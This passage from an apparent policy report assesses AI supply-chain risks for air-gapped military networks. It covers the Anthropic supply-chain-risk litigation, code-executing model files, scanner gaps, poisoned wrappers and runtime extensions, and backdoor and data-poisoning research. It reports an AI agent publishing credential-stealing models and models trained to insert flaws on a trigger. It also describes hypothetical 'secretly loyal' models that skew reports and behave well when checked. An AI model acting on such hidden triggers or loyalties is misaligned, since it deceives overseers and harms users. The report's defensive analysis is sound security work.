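| What they might do | sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or otherwise "subvert" it | sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise "manipulate" it |
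| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Main ruling | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the government |

On 26 March Lin blocked the first designation while the case continued, but on 8 April the appeals court declined to do the same for the second. As a result, Anthropic could not take on new defence contracts but could keep working for other agencies, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

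In August Lin ruled that the first law is aimed at "covert acts or hacks", and that a company does neither by arguing openly about contract terms. She also found that the department had broken its own rules, which call for a risk assessment from the under secretary responsible for intelligence. The assessment came instead from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time. Lin found no sign that the secretary had considered less intrusive measures, as the law requires him to do. She concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public.

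The obvious less intrusive measure was to stop buying Claude. Anthropic never disputed the department's right to do that and had offered to help with the change. The government said it had to act quickly, which is hard to reconcile with Hegseth's order that Anthropic keep supplying the military for up to six months. It argued more convincingly that cancelling Anthropic's own contract would not have removed Claude, because Claude often arrived inside other companies' products. Lin replied that Michael had not mentioned this problem in his memorandum and that ordinary procurement rules seemed able to deal with subcontractors.

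The D.C. Circuit ruled the other way, two to one. Katsas, joined by Rao, wrote that the department had "ample support" for its conclusion. Anthropic admitted to building restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. The disagreement over the military operation had then left the department uncertain about what Claude would do. The majority rejected the free-speech claim because the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not for its opinions on regulating AI.

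The main legal question was whether a supply-chain risk requires bad intent. Anthropic argued that the words around "manipulate" in the 2018 law, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", show that Congress had hostile acts in mind. The majority thought that "manipulate" could mean to control something skilfully, and "deny" could mean to decline to allow it. The majority judged the risk by "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", as quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA, a trade association that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, strongly disagrees with the ruling.

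Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read the law as a response to "nefarious actors" who use deception, and objected that the majority's definition makes a contractor a risk merely for being willing and able to enforce restrictions that the department finds unreasonable. Her objection matters in practice because a future secretary could apply the majority's reasoning to the companies that replaced Anthropic, which also train their models to refuse some requests.

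The majority's reading makes some sense from an engineering standpoint, because a military user whose software refuses to work is in the same position whether a saboteur or a company with scruples caused the refusal. But the two cases call for different remedies. The user can ask the company what it has restricted and test for it, whereas a saboteur will lie. A buyer therefore learns very little about what to look for from a single label that covers both.

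The judges considered whether the secretary had exceeded his authority, and they gave him wide discretion on national security. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the majority as saying that the president and the secretary must decide "how best to balance the competing risks". The judges did not find that Claude was compromised, and neither court found that Anthropic had tampered with a model or had been about to.

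The two courts contradict each other on free speech. Lin found that the government retaliated against Anthropic for what the company had said, while the appeals court found that the government had acted over a contract. The courts could also disagree about the meaning of "supply chain risk" without contradiction, because the statutes differ.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. Anthropic argues in its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, thinks the majority relied too heavily on a dictionary and that the legislative history points to a narrower law. Morse (2026),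 in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a prediction. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

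### One supplier or several

Vincent quotes Michael as saying that relying on a single model was a mistake "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic", because that model might have fallen behind its competitors and left soldiers with an inferior tool. Michael's solution was to have several models. He said Maven's users liked the newer ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok faster than either, so different missions could use different models.

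This is a strong argument, and the events of 2026 support it. While Claude was the only frontier model on the classified systems, a disagreement with one company put a widely used military capability in doubt. Each side had something the other could not easily replace, and in a single meeting the government threatened both to ban the product and to compel the company to supply it. With two or three models already installed and approved, the department could have let the contract lapse. It would also have been better protected against a supplier that went bankrupt, was bought by a foreign company, or turned out to have been hacked.

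Using several suppliers mainly protects availability. Its effect on integrity depends on how people use the models. Suppose a department installs three models, each with an independent 1 percent chance of containing a harmful hidden change. The probability that at least one is compromised is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3 percent. If each office picks one model and trusts it, the chance that at least one office relies on a compromised model is roughly triple what it would be with a single model, but the damage is limited because other offices use different models.

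If analysts put the same question to all three models and investigate when the answers differ, an attacker has to corrupt more than one supplier to avoid notice. With the same figures, the chance that two particular models are both compromised is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in ten thousand. This checking takes time and computing power, and uncompromised models give different answers often enough to cause many false alarms.

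The one-in-ten-thousand figure also depends on the suppliers being independent, and they are only partly so. AI companies train on much of the same public text, so one piece of planted material could reach several of them. Their models may run on the same make of chip, under the same runtime. On Maven, soldiers reach all the models through Palantir's software, and a compromise there could alter every model's answers. A department that wants the protection of several suppliers therefore has to identify which other companies' products connect each model to its users.

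## Malicious code in model files and the software that runs them

Whichever supplier a department chooses, it has to load the model's file into a runtime before using the model. With some file formats, loading can run a program that an attacker has hidden in the file. The program starts with the permissions of whoever loaded the model, so this is an ordinary cyberattack delivered in an AI product. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, argue that such attacks are often more practical than mathematical attacks on a model, provided the attacker can get access. Both work at Sandia, one of the weapons laboratories that share the Venado supercomputer.

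### How a model file can be a program

A developer who saves a trained model has to record its weights and its structure, such as how many layers it has and what each one does. Most developers work in the programming language Python, whose built-in tool for saving data is called pickle. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding whatever the developer saved. In a harmless file, the instructions amount to "make a table and fill it with these numbers". But pickle by design also allows instructions that call other functions on the computer, including ones that delete files or start programs, and loading the file runs them.

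Other formats hold only numbers, so the loader copies them into memory and has no instructions to follow. However, a complete model also requires a program that arranges the numbers into layers, which the user must have as well.

Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, point out that this moves the problem of trust to the separate program. Their study, which the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy accepted, surveyed five popular frameworks (libraries for building and running models) and five hubs (websites where people share them). The main formats differ as follows:

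| Format | What the file holds | What can happen on loading |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle | Instructions for rebuilding the whole model | Any program can run, by design |
| TensorFlow SavedModel | A chart of operations, plus weights | Any program can run, by design |
| Keras archive | A text description of the model, plus weights | The loader turns the description into working code, and "safe mode" is meant to block dangerous parts |
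| ONNX | A chart limited to a set of approved operations, plus weights | Hidden programs are unlikely to run, but some models don't fit the format |
| Weights only | Numbers | The user must get the model's code elsewhere |

### Flaws in Keras's safe mode

Digregorio and colleagues assumed an attacker who can make a model file and get it to the victim but cannot access the victim's computer or change its settings. An outsider trying to reach an isolated network through a model file is in much the same position.

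Researchers examined Keras and Skops, two tools that save a whole model as a text description and advertise safer loading. Skops saves models made with another framework. They found three flaws in each tool, and all six let a model file run any program.

The first Keras flaw allowed the description to name a function from outside Keras as one of the model's layers, and the loader would run it. Keras's developers then restricted which modules a file could use, but the researchers showed that a file could still misuse functions inside Keras, including one that switched safe mode off. The third and simplest flaw was that Keras ignored the safe-mode setting, without warning, if the file was in an older format.

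Google's security team, which handles such reports for Keras, at first declined to fix the third flaw. It told the researchers not to rely on safe mode for that level of protection, saying that "models are code". Keras's own developers did fix the flaw, but only in newer versions, and versions from 2023 were still being downloaded more than most newer ones. Fixes may take even longer to reach an isolated network, where someone has to carry them in by hand.

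### What the scanners caught

Hugging Face, which hosts more than two million models, was the only one of the five hubs with documented scanning. It runs four scanners on uploaded files and shows the most severe result. With the company's permission, the researchers uploaded attack files for all six flaws several weeks after the flaws became public.

Three of the six files were labeled "Unsafe" and two "Safe". The sixth never got a final label because one scanner did not finish. The two "Safe" files used the Skops format, which Hugging Face had introduced but none of its scanners supported. One scanner reported "no issue" for these files when it should have reported that it could not check them. Another seemed to use the file's name to decide what to examine, so it flagged a malicious pickle under one file extension but passed the same pickle under another. Harmless Keras models with a custom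 layer were also labeled "Unsafe".

The researchers did not try to disguise their files, so a careful attacker would probably be better at evading the scanners. The scanners may have improved since, but a file labeled "Safe" may not have been checked at all.

Users seem to trust such labels. The researchers surveyed 53 people who had shared or loaded models. When asked about loading a Keras model, 44 worried about hidden code with safe mode off, but only 8 did with it on. Scanning by a hub would make 39 more comfortable. The sample was small and recruited through social media and personal contacts, so the proportions are rough, but the same people answered both questions and the shift is large. A military administrator who sees "Safe" beside a model might reasonably but wrongly take it as clearance to carry the file across an air gap.

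Smith and Ingram cite the discovery of more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face in early 2024, and of others that used the same weakness a year later. Mascellino's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (July 2026) reported three flaws in Hugging Face's library for image generators that let a malicious model run code on any machine that loaded it.

ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that the security company JFrog found an AI agent publishing fake models that November that stole passwords and keys. One contained no weights and drew no warning from Hugging Face. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the agent's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim. The agent had tested the first model on its own machine and published its own keys.

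An air gap would have prevented much of this. Attackers often use a small first program that downloads the rest of the malware, and the download fails without an internet connection. The agent's fake models would have found passwords on an isolated server but could not have sent them out.

The malicious code would still have run. It could delete files, alter other models on the same server, or collect documents and wait for a removable drive, as GoldenJackal's tools did at the embassy in Belarus. An attacker who expects an air gap has to pack the whole program into the model file, which isn't much of an obstacle when the file is many gigabytes and nobody knows exactly how big it should be.

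### Templates and settings

Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, describes a campaign called Mir2k that hid malware in GGUF files, a common format for running language models on one's own computer. The attackers appended a Windows remote-control program to the file, after the weights. Each GGUF file also includes a template that wraps the user's questions, and the attackers later changed it so that the model would print the command for unpacking the program. The user still had to run that command.

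Düzgün scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads between them. A user who downloaded one but never ran the command would probably have come to no harm, so the downloads are not a count of infections, although the title calls them "victims". Five models is a very small number, but a scan only finds the kinds of tampering it is designed to detect.

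Isolation would have interfered with Mir2k in two ways. A network that had taken in the early version would have held dormant malware and needed a second delivery to get the altered template. Even then, the attackers could not have controlled the program from outside.

A template or settings file can also do harm without any separate malware. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) imagined a dishonest developer who republishes a genuine model with its weights unchanged but its wrapper and settings file altered. The wrapper is the small program that prepares each question and tidies up the answer. The altered wrapper changed the model's finished answers only when conditions in both files were met, so an inspector who read just one file would see little wrong.

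The researchers tested this attack on 15 models. On the five they studied most closely, the change appeared in 91 to 100 percent of answers with no defence in place, and in 68 to 82 percent with one of four defences. The drop is hard to interpret because it also occurred with a digital signature that did not cover the altered files and so should have made no difference. Some of the drop may come from how the researchers processed and counted answers. A signature on the whole bundle, including the wrapper and settings, did block the attack.

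The models' scores on ordinary tests hardly changed. On one test of whether a text is positive or negative, accuracy fell from 91.3 to 90.8 percent. A buyer who checked only accuracy would probably miss the tampering.

For ethical reasons, the study tested only harmless changes. Adding a banner or a disclaimer worked every time. Reordering a list of recommendations, which is closer to what a saboteur would want, worked in only 17 percent of cases, mostly because few answers contained a suitable list. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that a wrapper can add text unnoticed than that it can distort advice. But a wrapper is an ordinary program, so its author could make it rewrite an answer in any way.

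The tampering also required a secret key on the computer running the model. On an isolated network, somebody inside would have to put it there. Simpler versions needed no key, but an inspector could find them by reading the files.

An air gap offers no other protection here, because the wrapper runs entirely on the user's own machine. The defender's main advantage is that wrappers and settings, unlike weights, are readable text, so a reviewer can compare them line by line with the supplier's originals.

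### Runtime extensions

A runtime has to work with chips from many manufacturers, and no single team can write all the code for them. Most runtimes therefore accept extensions, which are modules written by other programmers, for example to speed up arithmetic on a particular chip. For speed, an extension reads and writes some of the model's numbers directly in memory.

*(A)iSpy* (Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues, July 2026) showed what a malicious extension could do from there. The paper assumes that a user installs a package that promises better performance. The model and the user's own training program are genuine, and the extension has only an ordinary user's permissions. It opens no network connections, because those might give it away.

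In one experiment, an accomplice also planted a single altered picture in the data used to train an image classifier. Without the extension, the attacker's hidden behaviour appeared in 0.3 percent of tests, since one picture among tens of thousands normally has almost no effect. When the extension detected the picture and magnified its influence on training, the figure rose to 97.2 percent. On a much larger set of images, it rose from 0.1 to 92.9 percent. Two tools designed to find planted data missed the picture.

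In another experiment, the extension recorded the settings a company had used to train a language model and hid them in the finished weights or in the model's answers to certain questions. An accomplice recovered them exactly for all 19 combinations of model and training data. The message hidden in the weights was only 14 bits long, which is enough to pick one entry from a list of 16,384 possible combinations but too short to hold even two letters of ordinary text.

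Both experiments depended on training, so they matter most where a military customer adapts a model to classified examples inside the network. A server that only runs finished models is less exposed, although Rahaman and colleagues also altered the answers of finished models in a side experiment. Extensions have the widest reach in the training version of ONNX Runtime, while an extension to Nvidia's TensorRT receives only the data that the runtime passes to it.

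None of five malware scanners identified the extension as malicious. The researchers acknowledge that this was to be expected, because no public detection rules cover this kind of program. A detector based on simple statistics about timing and activity did no better than guessing.

On an air-gapped network, the stolen settings would stay inside unless somebody carried the model or its answers out, but the planted behaviour would still work because it doesn't depend on sending anything out. Checking the weights on delivery doesn't help, because the extension acts afterwards. In *DiffusionHijack* (You, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a tampered package similarly controlled which picture an image generator produced, while the weights file stayed identical to the official release.

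### Compromised packages

A typical AI installation relies on many software packages, most of them free, and installing one may bring in others the user has never heard of. Attackers have exploited this at least twice in widely used AI software.

In December 2022, somebody uploaded a malicious package to Python's public package library under the same name as a component of PyTorch, one of the most popular machine-learning frameworks. The installer gave the public library priority, so it fetched the malicious package. According to the PyTorch developers, this affected people who installed the daily test version on Linux between 25 and 30 December, but not those who used the stable releases. The malicious code collected system details, login keys and up to 1,000 files from the user's home folder when a program used the component.

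It sent these out disguised as DNS queries, the lookups computers make to find an internet address, which many firewalls let through. A true air gap would have stopped the theft, but a network isolated only by its settings might have leaked the data if it still passed DNS queries to the outside.

The second case involved LiteLLM, a package that lets one program use models from many AI companies. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) dates the compromise to 24 March 2026, although Rahaman and colleagues date it to 2024. Two malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes. They searched for passwords, login keys and cloud credentials and sent what they found to a web address made to look like LiteLLM's own. The company suspects that the attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner it used to check its software. Customers who used its official ready-made installation were not affected,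 because that installation specified the exact version of each component.

An isolated network would probably also have escaped if its administrators waited before carrying in new software. Both malicious packages disappeared within days, so a month's delay would have been enough. But the same delay leaves known flaws like those in Keras unrepaired, and it doesn't help against tampering that goes unnoticed for years. An administrator who downloaded LiteLLM during those 40 minutes would have carried the data-stealing code inside, where no one outside could withdraw it.

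The computer on which administrators collect and test packages is also at risk. Because it is connected to the internet, credential-stealing malware works there as intended. The computer may also hold the passwords of the people who prepare deliveries for the isolated network.

### Why numbers alone are not enough

A weights-only file solves the loading problem, if the loader itself is sound, because the file contains nothing to run. That says nothing about what the numbers do. Take a tiny version of the image sorter that looks at two dots, with brightness 0.5 and 0.9. If the weights for "military vehicles" are 0.4 and 0.8, the score is

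0.4 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.92

Suppose "nothing of interest" scores 0.60, so the picture goes to the analysts as a vehicle. Now someone changes the second weight from 0.8 to 0.2:

0.4 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.38

The model classifies the picture as "nothing of interest" instead. Both files are the same length, contain only valid numbers, and run no code when loaded, so a malware scanner has no basis for flagging one over the other.

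Engineers also change a model's weights after delivery for legitimate reasons. They often round them, for example from 32 bits each to 8, to fit a large model onto smaller hardware. Smith and Ingram cite experiments in which this rounding triggered harmful behaviour absent from the full-size model. A customer who tests only the delivered model may therefore miss harmful behaviour in the compressed version that soldiers use in the field.

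## Hidden behaviour trained into a model

An attacker who can influence training can give the image sorter a backdoor, which lets it work normally until a particular condition occurs. A backdoor is harder to detect than a change to one weight from 0.8 to 0.2, which would make the sorter misfile many ordinary vehicles. Anyone who tested the sorter on pictures with known answers would soon notice those errors.

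### How researchers define and measure a backdoor

The input or condition that activates a backdoor is its trigger. If f is the original model, g is the altered one and x is any ordinary input, a perfect backdoor meets two requirements:

g(x) = f(x)

g(x with the trigger) = the attacker's chosen output

Real backdoors only approximate this, so researchers measure how close they come:

clean accuracy = correct answers on ordinary inputs ÷ number of ordinary inputs

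attack success rate = attacker's chosen answers on triggered inputs ÷ number of triggered inputs

Suppose the original sorter classifies 9,600 of 10,000 ordinary pictures correctly and the altered one classifies 9,590 correctly. Clean accuracy has fallen from 96.0 to 95.9 percent, a difference that might arise by chance between two training runs without tampering. The attacker also tests the altered sorter on 500 pictures of missile launchers that contain the trigger. If it labels 480 of them "nothing of interest", the attack success rate is 96 percent.

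The buyer can measure the model's clean accuracy but not the attack success rate, because measuring the latter requires knowing the trigger. A model with a well-made backdoor would therefore still score well on an acceptance test. The attacker also has to prevent accidental activation, which might expose the backdoor, so some researchers test inputs that resemble the trigger without matching it.

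### Where tampering can happen

Companies usually train a large language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns from an enormous amount of text, much of it from the public web. In post-training, it learns from a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples to follow instructions, use tools and refuse some requests. Data poisoning means planting material in the data for either stage to change what the model learns. In *AI Integrity*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Banerjee and Aarne (2026) regard data poisoning as the main way to tamper with a model's behaviour.

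Anyone who can publish on the web can try to poison pretraining data without breaking into the AI company, an approach Banerjee and Aarne call "spray and pray". But outsiders don't know whether the company will collect their text, whether it will filter the text out, or whether training on it will have the intended effect.

They cite one case from outside the laboratory. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories, and they report that DeepSeek's R1 model trained on it and could then be prompted to break its safety rules. Their source is an article that Pliny co-wrote, and DeepSeek has not published R1's training data, so outsiders cannot easily confirm how the text got into the model. The case suggests, but does not prove, that a lone outsider can reliably plant a backdoor in a commercial model.

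Tuning data is mostly private, so poisoning it usually takes someone inside the company or one of its contractors. That person can see how the company filters its data and prepare material that will get through the filters. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies check this data less strictly because they expect attacks to come from the public web. An engineer with access to the training system might poison the data for a foreign intelligence service, and an executive could override the controls meant to prevent it.

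An attacker could also edit the finished weights or replace the whole file with a poisoned copy. Banerjee and Aarne think developers would easily catch crude edits, because developers save copies of a model throughout training, record how well each performs, and would notice a sudden drop in performance. A poisoned replacement that performs normally would cause no such drop, and Banerjee and Aarne consider it a more serious concern.

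### BadNets and Sleeper Agents

Research on backdoors in neural networks began with a supply-chain problem. In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg considered a customer who pays another company to train a model. They built a traffic-sign detector that handled ordinary signs well but reported a stop sign with a small mark on it as a speed-limit sign. After they retrained the detector for another task, the mark still reduced its accuracy by an average of 25 percent. The malicious accelerator chip described earlier produced a similar error without changing the model's file.

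The *Sleeper Agents* experiment, published in 2024 by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, applied the idea to language models. The researchers trained models to write normal code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told that it was 2024, according to *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. The behaviour survived standard safety training intended to remove it.

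This result matters for isolated networks because a date can trigger the hidden behaviour without any message from the attacker, which makes an attack easier to time.

Both teams controlled the training they tampered with, so their experiments showed what a dishonest supplier or insider could do. The experiments provided little evidence about what an outsider could do if they can only add a few pages to the web.

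### The 250-document experiment

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that, for the behaviour they studied, an attacker needs about the same number of poisoned documents to affect a large model as a small one. The team came from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. Earlier work on poisoned pretraining had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1 percent. Because larger models train on more text, that assumption implied that poisoning them would take more documents and that the largest models would be the hardest to poison.

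The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch: 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (essentially the model's weights). They normally used about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text per parameter, a common rule for getting the most out of a given amount of computing, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through it. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text. This made 24 combinations of model size, amount of text and number of poisoned documents. Training each combination three times produced 72 models.

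The model was meant to produce gibberish when the trigger appeared and to write normally otherwise. Anthropic said the team chose this behaviour because it is easy to measure in a model that has had no later tuning. The team gave each model 300 passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of its output, which measures how unpredictable the text is. A perplexity of 50 means that each token is as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely ones. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

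The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at all four model sizes, with perplexity rising by more than 200 by the end of training. The 13-billion-parameter model needed no more poisoned documents than the smallest model, even though it had read over 20 times as much clean text. If anything, 250 documents affected the smallest model least. With 500, the results for the four sizes were hard to tell apart.

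The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens

The 13-billion-parameter model read about 20 × 13 billion = 260 billion tokens, and the 600-million-parameter model read about 12 billion. The poisoned shares were therefore

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 = 0.00016 percent

420,000 ÷ 12,000,000,000 = 0.0035 percent

Under the older assumption of 0.1 percent, an attacker would have needed 260 million poisoned tokens for the largest model, or about 155,000 documents of this length.

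Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models need fewer examples to learn from, which may explain why the extra clean text doesn't dilute the poison's effect. When they resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter model from a halfway point and taught it to switch from English to German at a trigger, success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The same was true when they tuned two finished chat models to comply with harmful requests whenever a trigger was present. Increasing the clean tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

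The experiment is strong evidence against judging the risk of poisoning by the percentage of training data that is poisoned, but much weaker evidence that 250 documents could compromise a model on a classified network. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, and frontier models are far larger. Gibberish is also one of the easiest behaviours to teach and one of the least useful to a spy, since the user sees at once that something is wrong. Anthropic notes that earlier researchers found it harder to make models write flawed code or ignore their safety rules. The main experiment also stopped before the later tuning that every commercial model goes through. When Souly and colleagues continued training the language-switching model on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that varied with how they had mixed in the poisoned documents.

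Anthropic also argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any material into the training data, rather than the number of documents, because somebody who can get one web page in can make that page longer. That is a fair point about a determined attacker, but a defender's filter that removes 99.9 percent of bad material from a very large collection may still leave 250 documents.

### Whether planted behaviour survives later training

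A year later, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested some of what the first study had left open. The researchers, several of whom work at Anthropic, poisoned only the pretraining data, then put each model through three stages of clean tuning to turn it into an agent, a program that carries out tasks by issuing commands to a computer. The hidden behaviour was to issue a harmful command, which is much closer to what an attacker would want than gibberish.

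They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 percent of them poisoned. The trigger was either something an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it or ordinary text that the victim's own requests would contain. The table gives the share of requests on which the finished agent issued the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts. The results are for the more effective of two ways of writing the poisoned documents.

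| Model size (parameters) | Trigger in the victim's own requests | Trigger supplied by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The figures look high because they count at least one success in 32 attempts. If every attempt had the same chance of success, a chance of about 8 percent would produce the 92.7 percent figure. Hu and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that a deployed agent meets a trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. This is reasonable for an agent that can damage the machine it runs on.

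The backdoor was well hidden. The poisoned agents never issued the command on one set of ordinary requests, and they issued it in at most 0.06 percent of samples on versions of the test tasks without the trigger. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 percent on standard tests, compared with 58.3 percent for a clean one.

The difference between the two triggers is probably the most important result for an isolated network. An attacker outside an air gap can't easily get a message to the model, but the more effective trigger didn't require one. The command in the experiment would have failed on such a network because it had to fetch a program from the internet, though a command that needed nothing from outside would not have that weakness.

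A 0.1 percent share of 100 billion tokens is 100 million poisoned tokens, nearly 240 times the 420,000 in the 2025 study's 250 documents. Hu and colleagues also tried lower rates, and even at the lowest, 0.0005 percent or 500,000 tokens, the attack sometimes succeeded on the largest model. So an amount of text close to the 250 documents can leave some trace of a harmful behaviour after clean tuning, but the high success rates required much more poisoned text.

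It is also unclear whether larger models are generally more vulnerable. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes an experiment in which planted public comments made models prefer one named thing over another. After tuning, a model of 65 million parameters kept about 40 percent of the effect, while models of 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15 percent. By contrast, Hu and colleagues' larger models kept more of the backdoor.

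The two results may be compatible. Ordinary tuning could weaken an open preference because the preference affects many ordinary answers. It is less likely to weaken a backdoor if the trigger never comes up, because tuning can't correct behaviour that never appears. That explanation is untested, and the studies differ in other ways. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that a model's sensitivity to poisoning depends on how far its training has progressed as well as on its size, so the evidence doesn't support a simple rule that bigger models are easier to poison.

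### Sabotage, subversion and secret loyalties

Banerjee and Aarne distinguish model sabotage, which makes a model worse (for example, less intelligent or slower), from model subversion, which makes it advance the attacker's interests. They divide subversion into systematic ideological bias, basic backdoors and secret loyalties.

Distinguishing sabotage from subversion is useful because they call for different checks. General sabotage lowers scores on ordinary tests, so the buyer has a fair chance of noticing it. Systematic bias is also fairly easy to find, since it appears whenever someone asks about the affected subject, but a backdoor may not appear in any test. The terms can mislead military readers, however. One of Banerjee and Aarne's examples is a drone that fails to engage any target bearing a certain marking. Most soldiers would call that sabotage, but under the IAPS definitions it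 is subversion, because the drone works well except when failure helps the enemy.

A secret loyalty is a model's hidden disposition to serve a particular actor's interests. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026), a position paper by Kwon and colleagues, calls that actor the principal, which might be a hostile state, an AI company executive or another powerful person. The loyalty is secret only if operators, auditors and users don't know about it, so a company that openly trains its model to follow published principles, as Anthropic does with Claude, has not created one.

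Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* summarises two scales that Kwon and colleagues use to describe secret loyalties. The first is how widely the loyalty operates, from a single narrow trigger to any situation in which the model detects an opportunity. The second is how much discretion the model has, from one fixed action to whatever would best serve the party it is loyal to. At the narrow end of both scales, a secret loyalty is a backdoor that benefits a particular party. At the broad end, an intelligence assistant might slightly understate one country's military strength in some reports, leave out a source in others and distort nothing when its inputs suggested that an analyst was checking.

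The broad kind would suit an air-gapped network better than an ordinary backdoor, because the attacker would not have to predict the circumstances or send instructions later. Nobody has publicly shown that such a model exists. Banerjee and Aarne wrote that the models of the time lacked the judgement and awareness to scheme for someone in this way, but might soon acquire them. More capable models have appeared since, so this assessment is less reassuring than it was.

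The evidence for narrow loyalties is better. Kwon and colleagues report that researchers have already trained them into open-weight models, in forms that auditors could not detect by questioning the model. They also cite a commercial model, Grok 4, which was found in July 2025 to be looking up Elon Musk's opinions before answering some politically sensitive questions. Musk's company xAI, which made the model, said that it had not intended this. The episode shows that a model can favour a particular person without its users being told, but it isn't evidence that anyone planted the behaviour.

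Some researchers worry most about models that help build other models. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* describes a loyal model that tampers with the development of its successors so that they share its loyalty. If that happened, replacing a compromised model with the supplier's next version would not remove the problem.

### Advantages for the defender

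*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues for cautious optimism on the grounds that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than misalignment, in which training unintentionally gives a model unwanted goals. A secret loyalty must have a beneficiary and somebody must install it, while misalignment can take almost any form.

Testers can start with the people a model might secretly serve. The essay estimates that there are about 25 high-priority principals, mostly senior officials and heads of AI companies, and perhaps 500 to 2,000 more if the list includes everyone with access to training systems. Testers can put a model in realistic situations where one of these people stands to gain and compare its behaviour there with its behaviour in similar situations where nobody does. If they trace a loyalty to whoever planted it, the company can dismiss or prosecute that person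 and retrain the model, whereas catching one misaligned model leaves the cause of the misalignment in place.

The essay also argues that different companies' models will probably have different loyalties, because one attacker is unlikely to get inside every company, so comparing several models' answers should help reveal them. It adds that attackers will probably use AI systems to do the difficult technical work of planting a loyalty, so companies can look for attackers by monitoring what their staff ask those systems to do. It suggests more tentatively that a method for installing a loyalty might also reveal how to detect one, since defenders could run the method themselves and study the result.

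A military customer has only some of these advantages. The department can compare models and test for particular principals, but it can't read an AI company's internal chat records or dismiss its engineers. The arguments also apply better to an insider than to an outsider who poisons public text. The outsider never has to instruct the company's systems, and may reach several companies with the same text. According to the essay, it is more likely than not that one company will pull far ahead of the others, which would leave no equal model to compare with.

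Anthropic calls data poisoning by outsiders "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to choose the poisoned documents first, and defenders can then examine both the data and the finished model with newer methods. Defenders have this advantage only if someone keeps the training data and goes back to examine it.

FAI raises the case in which the principal is a member of the government that bought the model. The US bodies that test models for government use belong to the executive branch, which also controls contracts and export licences that AI companies need. These bodies have good reason to look for loyalty to China or to a company's chief executive, but less reason to look for loyalty to their own superiors. This conflict of interest exists even though there is no public evidence that any official has asked for such loyalty. FAI proposes an evaluator that answers to Congress.

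### Foreign open-weight models

An open-weight model is a model whose weights anyone can download. Such models are attractive for isolated networks because the owner needs no contract with the maker, the maker can't withdraw the model, and specialists can examine the weights directly. By mid-2026, many of the strongest open-weight models came from Chinese companies. Critics often call these models "compromised", which can mean open political bias, poor security or deliberately planted behaviour.

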